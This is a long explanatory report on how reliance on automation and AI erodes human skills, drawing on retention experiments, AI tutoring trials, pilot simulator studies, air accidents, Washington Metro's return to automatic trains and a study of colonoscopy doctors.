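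Every refresher reduced mistakes in all three studies, and practice reduced them most. This went against a well-known result from classroom learning, where being tested on material fixes it in memory better than studying it again. Frank and Kluge had expected practice to work best, because the classroom result rests mostly on verbal material. Their earlier work had also found that a hands-on test of a procedure preserves skill better than a written one. On this evidence, a utility that checks its staff's manual skills with a written quiz would be using one of the weaker methods.

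Kluge, Silbert and colleagues (2019), in *Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress*, added social pressure because managers tend to stand behind the operators when a plant is down. After the two-week gap, half of the 76 students first did a mock job interview and counted backwards in seventeens, on camera, before two unfriendly judges in white coats. The rest did similar exercises with no audience. Students without a refresher did significantly worse. Those under stress produced as much gas as the others but were worse at monitoring the extra tank. This is a concern for manual running, where a crew has to work one valve while watching everything else.

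These experiments give good evidence that a random half-hour of practice helps after two weeks, compared with no practice. The final test came only a week after the refresher, so they don't show whether a drill still helps six months later. The students also repeated the procedure they had practised, while an operator in an emergency may face a fault that no procedure covers. They worked through a screen, with the sensors and the control network intact, so the results apply to running a plant without automatic decisions, and hardly at all to running it from handwheels.

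### Automation that fails and AI help that stops

Someone who practised a skill yesterday may still respond badly when an automatic system fails, because they were not actively involved in running it. This problem is separate from skills fading over months. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, pooled 18 experiments in which people worked with more or less automation. At the lower end a system gathers and interprets information, further up it recommends or chooses an action, and at the top it also carries the action out. As long as everything worked, people with more automation did better and, less consistently, had a lighter workload. When the automation failed they did worse, and they had a poorer grasp of what was going on.

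The harm was most likely to appear where automation moved from interpreting information to choosing actions. A model that recommends a coagulant dose is therefore riskier than one that shows operators a forecast of the river's turbidity. The failures in such experiments typically follow hours of supervision at most, so they show short-term effects on attention and understanding but provide little evidence about lost skill.

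Randomised trials of generative AI are more relevant to the other half of deskilling, in which newcomers never learn the skill. In the largest well-known trial, *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some of nearly a thousand Turkish high school students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chat interface scored 48% better on the practice problems than those with only their books and notes, but 17% worse on the exam that followed, which they took without AI. A second version, which gave hints written with teachers' help and held back the answers, raised practice scores by 127% and largely removed the harm in the exam. The harm therefore came from how students used the tool, which was mostly to get answers.

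A much smaller trial found a similar effect in adults learning something for work. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz immediately afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. People who asked the assistant for explanations tended to score well, while those who handed it the whole task scored badly. However, participants chose how to use the assistant, so the people who asked for explanations may have scored better because they were keener to learn.

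Both trials studied people learning a skill, so they did not measure how an existing skill fades when AI takes over the work. The results suggest that a waterworks trainee who learns by accepting a model's recommended dose each time will understand dosing less well than one who started with jar tests. Requiring trainees to commit to a dose before seeing the model's might do much less harm, though neither trial tested this.

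### From students to operators of twenty years' standing

These results may not apply to a veteran plant operator, who has had thousands of hours of training where the students had two. Earlier reviewers considered extra training past the point of competence the strongest protection against forgetting. Arthur and colleagues found only a weak effect, but just 30 of their results gave any information on it, and the amounts of extra training varied little. Extra training in such experiments might mean five or ten more attempts after the first ten, far less practice than an operator gets over a career at one plant.

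Experience probably helps people retain skills. Marina Klostermann, who worked on a review of the field at Ruhr University Bochum (2022), reports that people with more experience, ability and motivation were more likely to retain a complex skill for a long time and to apply it in new situations. Arthur and colleagues cite a 1979 study by the psychologist Harry Bahrick in which people with earlier training retained more, although everyone had reached the same level by the end of the new training. If two operators get the same mark on an annual test, the one who ran the plant by hand for ten years will probably keep the skill long after the recent recruit has lost it.

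No experiment of this kind has measured how much twenty years of experience protects a skill, or whether that protection outlasts ten years of watching a screen. Experiments on students can show which parts of a skill fade first and which refresher works better, because random assignment makes those comparisons fair and there is no strong reason for the order to reverse in older workers, but they can't show how fast a veteran's skills fade. A manager who applied the accuracy column directly to veterans would retrain all of them within the year, while ignoring it would mean assuming that experience protects them, which nobody has tested in a waterworks. The students also worked alone, whereas running a plant by hand requires people at different valves to coordinate, and Arthur and colleagues identified the fading of team skills as a gap in the research.

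A utility could fairly easily measure how operators' skills fade by asking them, without warning, to wash a filter by hand or choose a dose from a jar test, and comparing the results with how long each had gone without doing the task. Simulator tests of working airline pilots, and a study of doctors who performed colonoscopies without AI after getting used to it, are closer to this kind of test than any experiment with students.

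## Airline pilots: simulator tests and accident reports

Flight simulators record exactly how far a pilot strays from the intended path, so they can help show how years of supervising automation affect an experienced operator. Airliner automation is conventional, so the tests don't show how people would cope without AI.

### Levels of flying by hand

Four automated systems guide and control an airliner for most of a flight. The flight management computer holds the route and tracks the aircraft's position along it. The flight director calculates how far to raise the nose or bank the wings, and shows the result as bars on the pilot's main display. The autopilot moves the controls to match, and the autothrottle, which Airbus calls autothrust, sets the engine power. Pilots can switch these off in several combinations.

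| Switched off | What the pilot takes over |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Programming the systems and watching them |
| Autopilot | Moving the controls to follow the flight director's bars |
| Autopilot and autothrottle | Also setting engine power |
| Autopilot and flight director, often the autothrottle too ("raw data") | Reading speed, height, attitude and course from the basic instruments and working out how to steer |

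Manual flying skill usually means the last row, flying on basic instruments alone, according to a definition quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation.

Even raw-data flying can depend on computers. When an Airbus pilot moves the sidestick, flight-control computers calculate how to move the surfaces on the wings and tail, and they make up for the lift lost in a turn. A degraded mode called direct law removes most of that help. Flying an Airbus on raw data is therefore more like setting a waterworks pump to "manual" on a screen than turning a handwheel.

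### Sixteen pilots in a 747 simulator

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 volunteers who flew the Boeing 747-400 for US airlines and averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours. Every pilot flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach, in which the crew gives up the landing and climbs away. They flew all three by hand, both with the flight director and on raw data. They also flew the arrival on autopilot. The researchers counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed or 300 feet from the assigned height, or let the course needle reach the end of its scale.

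| Share of tasks with an error | Autopilot | By hand, with flight director | By hand, raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival: course | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Arrival: speed | 8% | 23% | 15% |
| Arrival: height | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Approach: line to the runway | not flown | 0% | 6% |
| Approach: descent path | not flown | 0% | 13% |
| Approach: speed | not flown | 0% | 6% |
| Approach: height | not flown | 0% | 0% |
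| Missed approach: course | not flown | 6% | 13% |
| Missed approach: speed | not flown | 6% | 38% |
| Missed approach: height | not flown | 0% | 6% |

Only the difference in speed errors during the missed approach was statistically significant. The paper's table shows 12 errors in 32 tasks on raw data and 2 with the flight director, although its text describes the reverse. Casner and colleagues concluded that the pilots had kept their instrument reading and hand control reasonably well, with some rustiness. But sixteen pilots are too few to reveal modest differences on individual measures, and in the approach and missed approach, pilots did worse on raw data on six of the seven measures and equally well on the other.

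The pilots had much more trouble keeping track of where they were. The researchers took away the flight management computer, so the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons and a chart. All but one could tune a beacon and fly to it. But four of the 16 failed to set the final approach course printed on the chart, seven misjudged the point at which they should give up the landing, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. Three went below the lowest height the chart allowed. Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without an error. The pilots evidently remembered how to use the equipment, but they failed to check the chart, place themselves on it and decide what came next. Casner called these tasks "flat-out intellectual work" in an interview with Inside Science.

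The researchers then introduced three instrument faults after disabling the system that would have warned of them:

| Fault | Noticed something wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's altimeter lagging | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% strayed from the assigned height |
| Pilot's heading indicator skewed | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% strayed from the assigned heading |
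| All airspeed readings wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% set off the stall warning |

Almost every pilot diagnosed the airspeed fault, but nearly all came close to a stall, in which the wings no longer produce enough lift to hold the aircraft up. Half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times. Pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better on any of the faults. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures.

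The researchers attributed the pilots' weaker thinking skills to how they use the time that automation frees. When asked about every two minutes what they were thinking about, pilots reported thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time on autopilot and 7% on raw data. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors and set off more stall warnings. This correlation among 16 pilots doesn't show that inattention caused their skills to decline, because weaker pilots may be more easily distracted.

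The difference between manual and cognitive skills may also have a simpler cause, which is that the pilots had practised the manual skills more. Eleven of the 16 sometimes practised with the autopilot off and the flight director on, while none practised navigating by beacons alone. The researchers also tested each pilot only once and had no record of how well the pilots had navigated when newly trained. Still, the difference matches the one that Mengelkoch and colleagues found in 1971, when they tested the same people before and after a gap in practice.

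### Short-haul and long-haul crews

A larger test in Germany compared pilots who land often with pilots who seldom do. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, used 126 pilots whom one European airline had picked at random from its rosters, which avoids the problem that confident pilots are likelier to volunteer. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, reanalysed the same flights and gave the average background of each group:

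| Group | Pilots | Flight hours | Years since flight school | Landings in past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 3,438 | 5.8 | 16.1 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 11,276 | 18.1 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 7,204 | 12.2 | 2.4 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 14,969 | 24.4 | 3.5 |

The autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before a simulated landing at Munich, in gusty wind and with cloud down to 270 feet. The pilots had to use raw data to follow two radio beams, one giving the line to the runway and the other the descent path. The display shows the distance from each beam in dots, and a pilot on a licence test may not stray more than one dot from either.

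Long-haul pilots strayed about twice as far from the runway line and descent path as short-haul pilots. Between 1,000 and 270 feet, the most demanding part of the approach, short-haul pilots were typically 0.12 to 0.15 of a dot off the runway line and 0.17 to 0.18 off the descent path. Long-haul pilots were 0.24 to 0.28 and 0.31 to 0.41 off. The ranges reflect two styles of flying, as pilots who corrected continually generally stayed closer to both than those who let small errors stand. Long-haul pilots more often let errors stand, perhaps to save effort on a task that had become harder for them. They also moved the stick more, often in two directions at once, which is the "stirring the pot" of the paper's title.

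Haslbeck and Hoermann concluded that recent practice predicted fine control better than total flight hours or time since flight school. Short-haul captains had left flight school six years earlier than long-haul first officers but still flew better approaches. The laboratory experiments could not settle how far long experience protects a skill, but it seems to protect fine control, at least, rather little.

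The study's weak point is that it can't fully separate a lack of practice from a difference in handling, because all the short-haul pilots flew the Airbus A320 and all the long-haul pilots flew the A340, which is more than four times as heavy. The difference in type may not have favoured the short-haul crews, since Airbus designs its cockpits to feel alike and gusts disturb a heavy aircraft less. But the researchers say that pilots can't fly the two types identically, and they would like another airline to repeat the test.

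### How the two results fit

Casner's pilots mostly kept their hand skills and Haslbeck's long-haul pilots seemed to have lost some of theirs, but the studies used very different standards. Casner and colleagues counted an approach error only when the needle reached the end of its scale, normally two dots from center. Most of Haslbeck's long-haul pilots would have passed that test easily, and a pilot can be twice as imprecise as a colleague and still land safely.

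Casner's study also couldn't show the effect that Haslbeck found, because it tested the same 16 pilots with more and less automation and had no group of well-practised pilots for comparison. The Munich test asked pilots to follow two needles for a few minutes and hardly tested whether they knew where they were. Together, the results suggest that experienced crews who seldom fly by hand lose some precision but usually keep enough, and have more trouble with mental tasks such as navigating and diagnosing faults. Nobody has yet compared how well short-haul and long-haul crews on the same type of aircraft do these tasks.

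Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues studied 57 pilots from one airline, probably among the 126, in an earlier paper, *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*. Seven of the 27 long-haul captains went outside the one-dot limit at some point, compared with two of the 30 short-haul first officers. The captains' performance also varied far more. An airline that looked only at the captains' average would miss the quarter who would have failed a licence test in that session.

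The pandemic grounded many pilots, which made it more urgent to learn what happens to pilots' skills when they stop flying altogether. *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), a study funded by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), tested 24 pilots on a simulated flight from Phoenix to Los Angeles. Eight were current, eight had last flown 6 to 12 months earlier, and eight had been away for one to two years. Knowledge of what the automation does and how its parts interact seemed to fade more than knowledge of basic flight control and engines. But half of all the pilots struggled to program and check a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait, and those who had been away did no worse than the current pilots. The results are tentative because each group had only four pilots per aircraft type, though they suggest that rusty pilots may mishandle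 the automation while it is still working.

### Air France 447 and Asiana 214

The two accidents that writers on manual skill cite most often both began with aircraft that pilots could still fly. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed probes of an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot and autothrust disconnected at about 35,000 feet while the captain was resting, so two co-pilots had to fly by hand. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. It hit the Atlantic less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard.

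The BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, concluded in 2012 that the crew never recognised the stall. Its reasons included that the pilots had no training in hand flying at high altitude or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed there, that they were surprised, that their teamwork broke down, and that no cockpit display clearly showed that the speed readings disagreed. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar mention the crash as a case of poor manual skill through lack of recent practice and training. The BEA's finding points mostly to skills the pilots were never taught, rather than skills they had lost, and more hand-flown landings would not have supplied them.

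Casner's airspeed fault loosely re-enacted this. Fourteen of the 16 pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning, as they should, but only five added power.

On 6 July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 approached San Francisco in clear weather, with the descent beam out of service. The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was still learning the 777, and an instructor sat beside him. The aircraft was too high, and while trying to bring it down the pilot flying unintentionally stopped the autothrottle from holding the speed. Nobody noticed the speed falling until too late, and the aircraft struck the sea wall short of the runway. Three of the 307 people aboard died.

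The US National Transportation Safety Board (2014) blamed the crew's handling of the descent, the unintended loss of automatic speed control, poor speed monitoring and the late decision to abandon the landing. It cited the complexity of the autothrottle and the pilot's inadequate training in visual approaches as contributing factors. It also criticised Asiana's preference for full automation and advised the airline to let its pilots fly by hand more. Visual approaches are part of basic flight training, but a June 2026 newsletter on Skybrary, the aviation safety library, reposted as *Eurocontrol med safety innspill* (2026), warns that airline crews used to highly automated approaches can find the occasional visual one difficult.

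Neither report can prove that automation had eroded the pilots' skills. Investigators would need to know how well the same pilots had flown years before, and how a well-practised crew would have done in the same situation. A newly trained crew might also have stalled the A330, and the Asiana pilot may have misunderstood the 777's autothrottle because he was new to it. The Skybrary article *Pilot Handling Skills* similarly argues that it would be wrong to blame weak handling for every accident that involved confusion, system faults, weather or poor teamwork.

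Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, identified 73 cases between 2010 and 2024 in which airliner crews lost control in flight. The reports on 41 of them cited poor manual skill, late recognition or wrong control inputs. Only the first of these is plainly a matter of manual skill, and Leonidov cautions that the effect of skill erosion on accident rates is hard to isolate. The count also leaves out crews who took over from a failed autopilot and landed without trouble.

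Leonidov's proposed training intervals need even more caution. He bases them on a forgetting curve on which skill would fall below his minimum of 80% after about two and a half months. He fits the curve partly to a 30% loss of cognitive skill in four months, which he attributes to Casner and colleagues, but they reported no such figure and tested nobody after a four-month gap.

### What regulators require and what airlines do

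The binding rules require little hand flying. A US airline pilot must have made three take-offs and three landings in the past 90 days, a requirement the long-haul pilots in the Munich test would easily have met. According to Leonidov, pilots also have regular simulator checks, and since 2019 they have had to train in recovering from stalls and other upsets. But the rules set no shorter interval for manual practice, and examiners usually see only brief stretches of manual flying within a longer scenario.

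The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), an advisory circular without legal force, holds every pilot responsible for being "fully capable" of flying the aircraft manually, and advises airlines to identify suitable opportunities for doing so on ordinary flights. In *AC 120-123*, a forum post, the pilot bLizZuE shares a passage that encourages crews to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically, and potentially the entire flight. It also lists combinations to practise, including one with the autopilot, flight director and autothrottle all off. Practising without the flight director matters because Casner and colleagues judged that following its bars by hand, the most common form of practice among their pilots, probably doesn't keep instrument reading sharp. For navigation and fault-finding, they suggested more frequent practice, possibly on computer-based simulators, or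 more active monitoring of the automation.

Its European counterpart, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), is more reserved. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), an EASA bulletin revised in June 2025, encourages airlines to train manual flying and, "when feasible", to practise it on passenger flights. According to the bulletin, policies vary greatly across Europe. Some airlines require full automation except for take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever they can below a certain height. EASA did not consider the concern serious enough for a binding directive.

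Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports a survey of training managers and chief pilots at 22 or 23 airlines (the article gives both numbers), which Sunjoo Advani presented at a training conference. About 30% of the airlines, or roughly seven, admitted knowing little about their pilots' manual flying skills. All the European respondents said that they practised hand flying on passenger flights as well as in simulators, but many airlines elsewhere discourage or forbid it on passenger flights. Less experienced pilots practise less than experienced ones, and some pilots avoid hand flying because the airline's flight-data monitoring might flag their deviations.

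The survey is far too small to establish the "crisis" in the headline, and it records what managers believe. Pilots' own beliefs are no more reliable. In an older study described by the Flight Safety Foundation, 30 airline pilots rated their skill highly, but their flying fell below the standard for a US airline licence on all five basic instrument manoeuvres they flew without automation. Advani also described recorded flight data from one airline outside Europe, where 25 to 30% of pilots used the rudder heavily after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. Their landings weren't necessarily bad, but recorded flight data are better evidence than a questionnaire.

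### Practising with passengers aboard

Switching off the autopilot for practice exposes passengers to a small risk but may make later flights safer. Hand flying also takes attention, which leaves the pilot at the controls with less to spare for traffic and radio calls and gives the other pilot more to watch. EASA, in contrast with the FAA, makes this case and says airlines should first carefully assess the conditions in which pilots may practise. The factors it lists include workload, weather, traffic, height and the crew's experience. It also wants pilots to use the automation when they are busy or when airspace rules require it.

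These limits rule out much of what pilots most need to rehearse. Airliners depend on the autopilot to hold their height in the high airspace where aircraft fly with reduced vertical spacing, so crews can't practise there the kind of hand flying that the Air France co-pilots suddenly had to do. They have to do that in a simulator, which costs money. Simulators are also the only sensible place to practise with false airspeed readings.

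Advani argues for practising on real flights because simulators are forgiving and leave out real weather, real traffic, fatigue and some of the surprise. A pilot who practises on a clear day in light traffic, with a colleague watching and the autopilot ready to switch back on, takes on little extra risk. That protection failed on Asiana 214. The captain was gaining experience on the aircraft type with passengers aboard, in good weather and with an instructor supervising, but the instructor didn't step in soon enough.

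EASA gives no figures for incidents during practice, and the FAA's advice gives none for accidents that practice has prevented. Airlines already have some relevant data from flight recorders, which store speed, height and control inputs. Airlines can compare deviations on hand-flown and automated approaches, and check whether pilots who practise more fly more precisely when the automation cuts out unexpectedly. EASA recommends that they use such monitoring to weigh the benefits of manual flying against its drawbacks and adjust their policies. To get reliable data, airlines would have to persuade pilots that a flagged deviation won't count against them.

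## Observation of people at work: railways, control rooms and clinics

Pilots in a simulator know they are being tested and that something will probably go wrong. On a railway, parts of the automation fail on ordinary working days, and control centres record how staff respond. Those records cover people of every age and length of service, over years rather than a single simulator session. But nobody chooses at random which crews lose their automation or when, so a change in traffic, rules or equipment can produce the same figures as a change in skill.

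### Grades of train automation

An international standard sorts urban railways into five grades, according to how much of the driving a machine does.

| Grade | Who drives | Who can take over |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A driver, by looking at the track, as on a tram | Already driving |
| 1 | A driver, with a protection system that brakes the train if it goes too fast or passes a stop signal | Already driving |
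| 2 | A machine accelerates, brakes and stops; a driver in the cab starts the train and usually works the doors | The driver in the cab |
| 3 | A machine; an attendant rides on the train but not in a cab | The attendant, if trained to drive |
| 4 | A machine, with nobody on board | Staff who first have to reach the train |

A metro that goes back to manual driving normally drops to grade 1. Track equipment still sends speed limits to the cab, and the train brakes itself if the driver ignores them. When that equipment fails too, the staff have to keep the trains apart by talking to one another.

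### Moving trains when the signalling fails

Many railways locate trains with track circuits, which pass a weak electrical current through the rails until a train's wheels short it out. If a circuit breaks, the equipment treats the track as occupied and holds the signal behind it at red. Trains stop safely and wait until people work out how to move them.

The driver calls the signaller by radio and gives the numbers of the train and the signal. Before authorising the driver to pass the red signal, the signaller has to establish that the track ahead is empty, for example by asking the previous driver whether he reached the next station with all his cars. In Britain the signaller gives this authorisation by voice and the driver repeats it back. On many continental railways the driver writes the order on a form as the signaller dictates it. The driver then moves off on sight, slowly enough to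 stop short of anything on the line.

The failure may also affect a set of points, the movable rails that send a train onto one track or another, so the signaller can't tell which way they are set. Somebody then has to walk out to them, wind them over with a crank, lock them with a clamp and report back before any train crosses.

Washington's Metro calls its version Stop and Proceed. Trains in this mode run without speed commands, at 15 mph at most, and only after a supervisor has established a "permissive block", according to *Rail Vehicle Operators Entering Stop and Proceed Mode Inspection* (2026) by the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission, the system's regulator. The inspectors examined seven cases from two days in June 2026, so some of the metro's drivers do get practice under real conditions.

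Working this way cuts a line's capacity by more than half. Suppose a metro with stations a mile apart normally runs twenty trains an hour, one every three minutes. With the signalling out, staff let only one train at a time into each stretch between stations. At 15 mph the mile takes four minutes. With another minute at the platform and two on the radio, trains run seven minutes apart, which allows eight or nine an hour, a little over two-fifths of normal. On a main line where staff can confirm a train's arrival only every ten miles, a train at 20 mph occupies the section for half an hour, so the line carries two trains an hour each way. Both examples are invented, but distance, speed and talking time limit capacity on any railway. A signaller who needs two minutes to give each authority to proceed can give only thirty an hour for the whole area, and a train may need a new one at every failed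 signal.

Most of this work depends on remembering procedure, which faded faster than hand control both in the laboratory and among instrument pilots. Railways can check the work against recordings. WMSC's *Permission to Pass Red Signal Radio Communication Inspection* (2026) describes how inspectors examined the way staff gave that permission by radio, after three Washington trains ran past red signals within two weeks in January 2026, compared with an average of one a month in 2025. For WMSC's *Automatic Train Protection ATP Cut Out Inspection 3* (2026), an inspector compared radio recordings, alarm logs and a replay of the control centre's screens with the rulebook for trains running with their automatic protection cut out. Few waterworks could reconstruct a manual shift in that much detail.

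### Signallers who work with automatic route setting

At many large control centres, signallers no longer set each route themselves. Software called automatic route setting follows the timetable, moving the points and clearing the signals as each train approaches. The signaller steps in when trains run late or the software sends the wrong train first.

In *Understanding Is Key* (2018), Nora Balfe, Sarah Sharples and John Wilson observed experienced signallers at four signalling centres for 90 minutes each and compared the signallers' behaviour with how much they said they trusted the software. Even at workstations with very similar traffic, some signallers intervened far more than others, and some spent much more time on things other than signalling. The signallers' trust was most closely related to whether they understood what the software was doing, whereas in laboratory studies trust usually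 depends most on how reliable the automation is.

Two signallers with the same post and years of service may therefore have had very different amounts of recent practice, which a manager can't see from the staff list alone. In an earlier simulator experiment by the same researchers (2015), signallers reported less workload the more automation they had, during both disruption and normal running. That is a good reason to install the software, but neither study measured whether anyone had lost the ability to work without it after years of using it.

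### Washington's Metro, by hand and by machine

Washington's Metro comes closest to a test on a whole workforce, because it stopped automatic driving for fifteen years and then restored it. Its trains had been able to run automatically since the system opened in 1976. The GW Hatchet's *Metro expands weekend hours automatic train operation* (2025) reports that in June 2009 a Red Line train in automatic mode hit a stopped train, killing nine people and injuring 80. Metro then switched to manual driving.

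WTOP's *How do Metro trains transition from manual to automatic modes?* (2024) notes that the automatic driving system had not caused the crash. A track circuit had failed to detect the stopped train, so the track equipment kept signalling the train behind to proceed. A person driving by hand would have received the same false speed commands. Switching to manual driving therefore removed a part that had worked and left staff relying on the part that had failed until Metro could repair it.

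For the next fifteen years drivers worked at grade 1. They controlled the speed within the limits shown in the cab, stopped the train at the platform mark and worked the doors. Much of this was already familiar. A Metro spokesman, quoted on the website of the US rail union BLET, said that before the crash drivers generally ran trains by hand for the first hour of every morning, in case work crews were still on the track, and wherever maintenance was going on. They had also worked the doors by hand since April 2008, after some had opened on the wrong side. When Metro dropped automatic driving, its drivers were therefore still in practice, which would not be the case on a grade 4 metro.

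Automatic driving returned to the Red Line on 15 December 2024, to the Green and Yellow lines on 23 May 2025 (Sundaram, *Automatic Train Operations Update*, 2025), and to the remaining lines on 15 June (Mass Transit, *WMATA begins automatic train operation on entire rail system*, 2025). The overruns in the table below come from WMSC's *7000 Series Railcar Software Update Initial Observation Run* (2025) and *Red Signal Overrun at Brentwood Rail Yard* (2026). The times and costs come from WMATA, the transit authority that runs the metro, in its *Automatic Train Operations Update* (2025) and a later presentation (WMATA, 2026).

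| | Mostly by hand | Mostly automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Station overruns, 1 January to 29 October | 111 (2024) | 538 (2025) |
| Red-signal overruns | 14 (2024) | 11 (2025); 9 (January to May 2026) |
| Red Line, end to end | 70 minutes | 66 minutes |
| Average passenger trip | 25 minutes | 23.5 minutes |
| Operating cost per mile | $13.25 | $12.38 |

A train overruns a station when it stops past the platform mark. Most Washington trains are eight cars long, the same length as the platforms, so a train that overruns carries its passengers on to the next station. Drivers overran much less often than the automatic system. By early April 2025 automatic trains on the Red Line had overrun 212 times in 674,249 stops, or about once in 3,200. WMATA's figure of 1.15 million stops a month for the whole system implies that drivers on the other lines overran about once in 39,000. Overruns by automatic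 trains fell from 84 in the first month to 13 in the three weeks to 5 April as staff dealt with the causes.

Equipment caused some of the station overruns. At Judiciary Square station, newer trains misread the track coils that mark the distance to the stopping point. WTOP's *Metro's early tests of automated trains are positive* (2025) reports that drivers also caused overruns by pressing a "station stop cancel" button, which overrides the automatic stop. After fifteen years of driving by hand, they had become unused to supervising automatic trains, and Metro has been disabling the button. WMATA's 2026 presentation gives an average of 7.5 overruns a day, about four times the daily rate in the regulator's 2025 count, so the two figures may not measure the same thing.

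Automatic driving does not account for all of the reduction in trip times. WMSC's *ATO Training Inspection* (2025) records that the regulator approved it together with a return to "design speed", the higher speeds the lines were built for. The published times combine the effects of both changes.

Red-signal overruns matter more, because they can end in a collision. WMATA reports none by trains in automatic mode. The total was 14 in 2024, when drivers ran nearly every train by hand, and 11 in 2025. Drivers passed nine red signals in the first five months of 2026, a higher monthly rate than in 2024, although they did much less driving by hand.

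Loss of practice would explain that, but so would the kind of manual driving that remains. WMSC's *Automatic Train Operation Violations* (2024) says Metro planned to keep manual driving when trains in both directions share one track, when crews are working on the line, in slippery conditions, and in rail yards. These situations are difficult, and most of the overruns may always have happened in them. The regulator also mentions campaigns against distracted driving. Chance is another possible explanation, since at 2024's rate about one five-month stretch in seven would have nine or more overruns.

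Yard driving would make a fairer comparison, because drivers have done it by hand throughout. If overruns per yard movement have risen since 2024, lack of practice on the main line becomes a more likely explanation. The regulator and Metro hold the records needed to check this.

### Driverless trains that somebody has to drive

When a grade 4 train stops between stations, the control centre first tries to restart it remotely. If that fails, a member of staff has to walk or ride to the train, unlock a covered driving panel and drive the train slowly to the next platform, or another train has to push it. Passengers wait, or leave the train and walk along the track. The staff who drive in these cases normally work in stations or on patrol and seldom drive.

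If the signalling fails, the protection system may stop a train from moving even with a person at the panel. According to Land Transport Guru, a local transport site, a review of rail faults in Singapore proposed looking at a bypass that would let staff drive such a train by hand to the next station at up to 18 km/h. At that speed a kilometre takes a little over three minutes, far less time than evacuating a full train into a tunnel.

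Drivers on the metro in Chennai, India, run trains by hand outside rush hours so that they can cope in an emergency, and switch to automatic mode at peak times to keep trains frequent, according to Metro Rail News' *Chennai Metro*. This is close to Bainbridge's proposal that operators run the process by hand for part of every shift. Driving by hand off-peak also means that a slow or clumsy stop delays fewer people. The article gives no figures on whether the practice works. In the United States, APTA, the public transport industry's association, has added a section on "alternate operating mode proficiency" to its training standard for rail operators.

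### What plant operators report

Factories and control rooms seldom keep records as complete as a railway's, so researchers mostly ask people. *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) reports Shoshana Zuboff's interviews in the 1980s with workers at American pulp and paper mills that were moving control from the factory floor to computer screens. Operators who had judged a boiler by its sound, or pulp by its feel, told her that they now felt cut off from the process. They described losing contact with the equipment as well as practice in moving valves, and a crew would need both to work the valves by hand after a computer failure.

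Data centres are going through a similar change with AI tools that detect faults and recommend repairs. *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (Weinschenk, 2026), a report for the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, draws on interviews with operators and a global survey of managers. In the survey, 40% of operators named fewer human errors as a possible benefit of AI, down 11 percentage points in a year. Managers also described staff so intent on scanning QR codes during their rounds that they walked past visible leaks of fuel and coolant, or batteries that had begun to swell and smell. A QR-code checklist is hardly automation, and the staff could have missed these faults without losing any skill, because their attention was on the checklist.

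These accounts help show what to look for, but they don't record how many times staff did notice the leak on their rounds. People are also poor judges of their own skill, as the airline pilots' self-ratings showed. Weinschenk says that direct research on skill decay in data centres is limited, so she draws on studies from other fields. One of them is a study of Polish doctors, so her report isn't independent evidence for that study's findings.

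### Polish doctors with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later. AI software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera passes. Some doctors use it on some days and not on others, so researchers can measure how skilled people perform without AI in real work, which they can't do on the railways.

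*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used records from four Polish centres that installed AI software at the end of 2021. Examinations were then randomly assigned by date to be done with or without it. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before installation and the three months after. It left out the first 100 examinations after installation at each centre, while the doctors got used to the tool. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average.

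| | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points, though the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points. It fell at all four centres and for most of the doctors. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, but these more dangerous growths were rare enough that the study could have missed a modest change.

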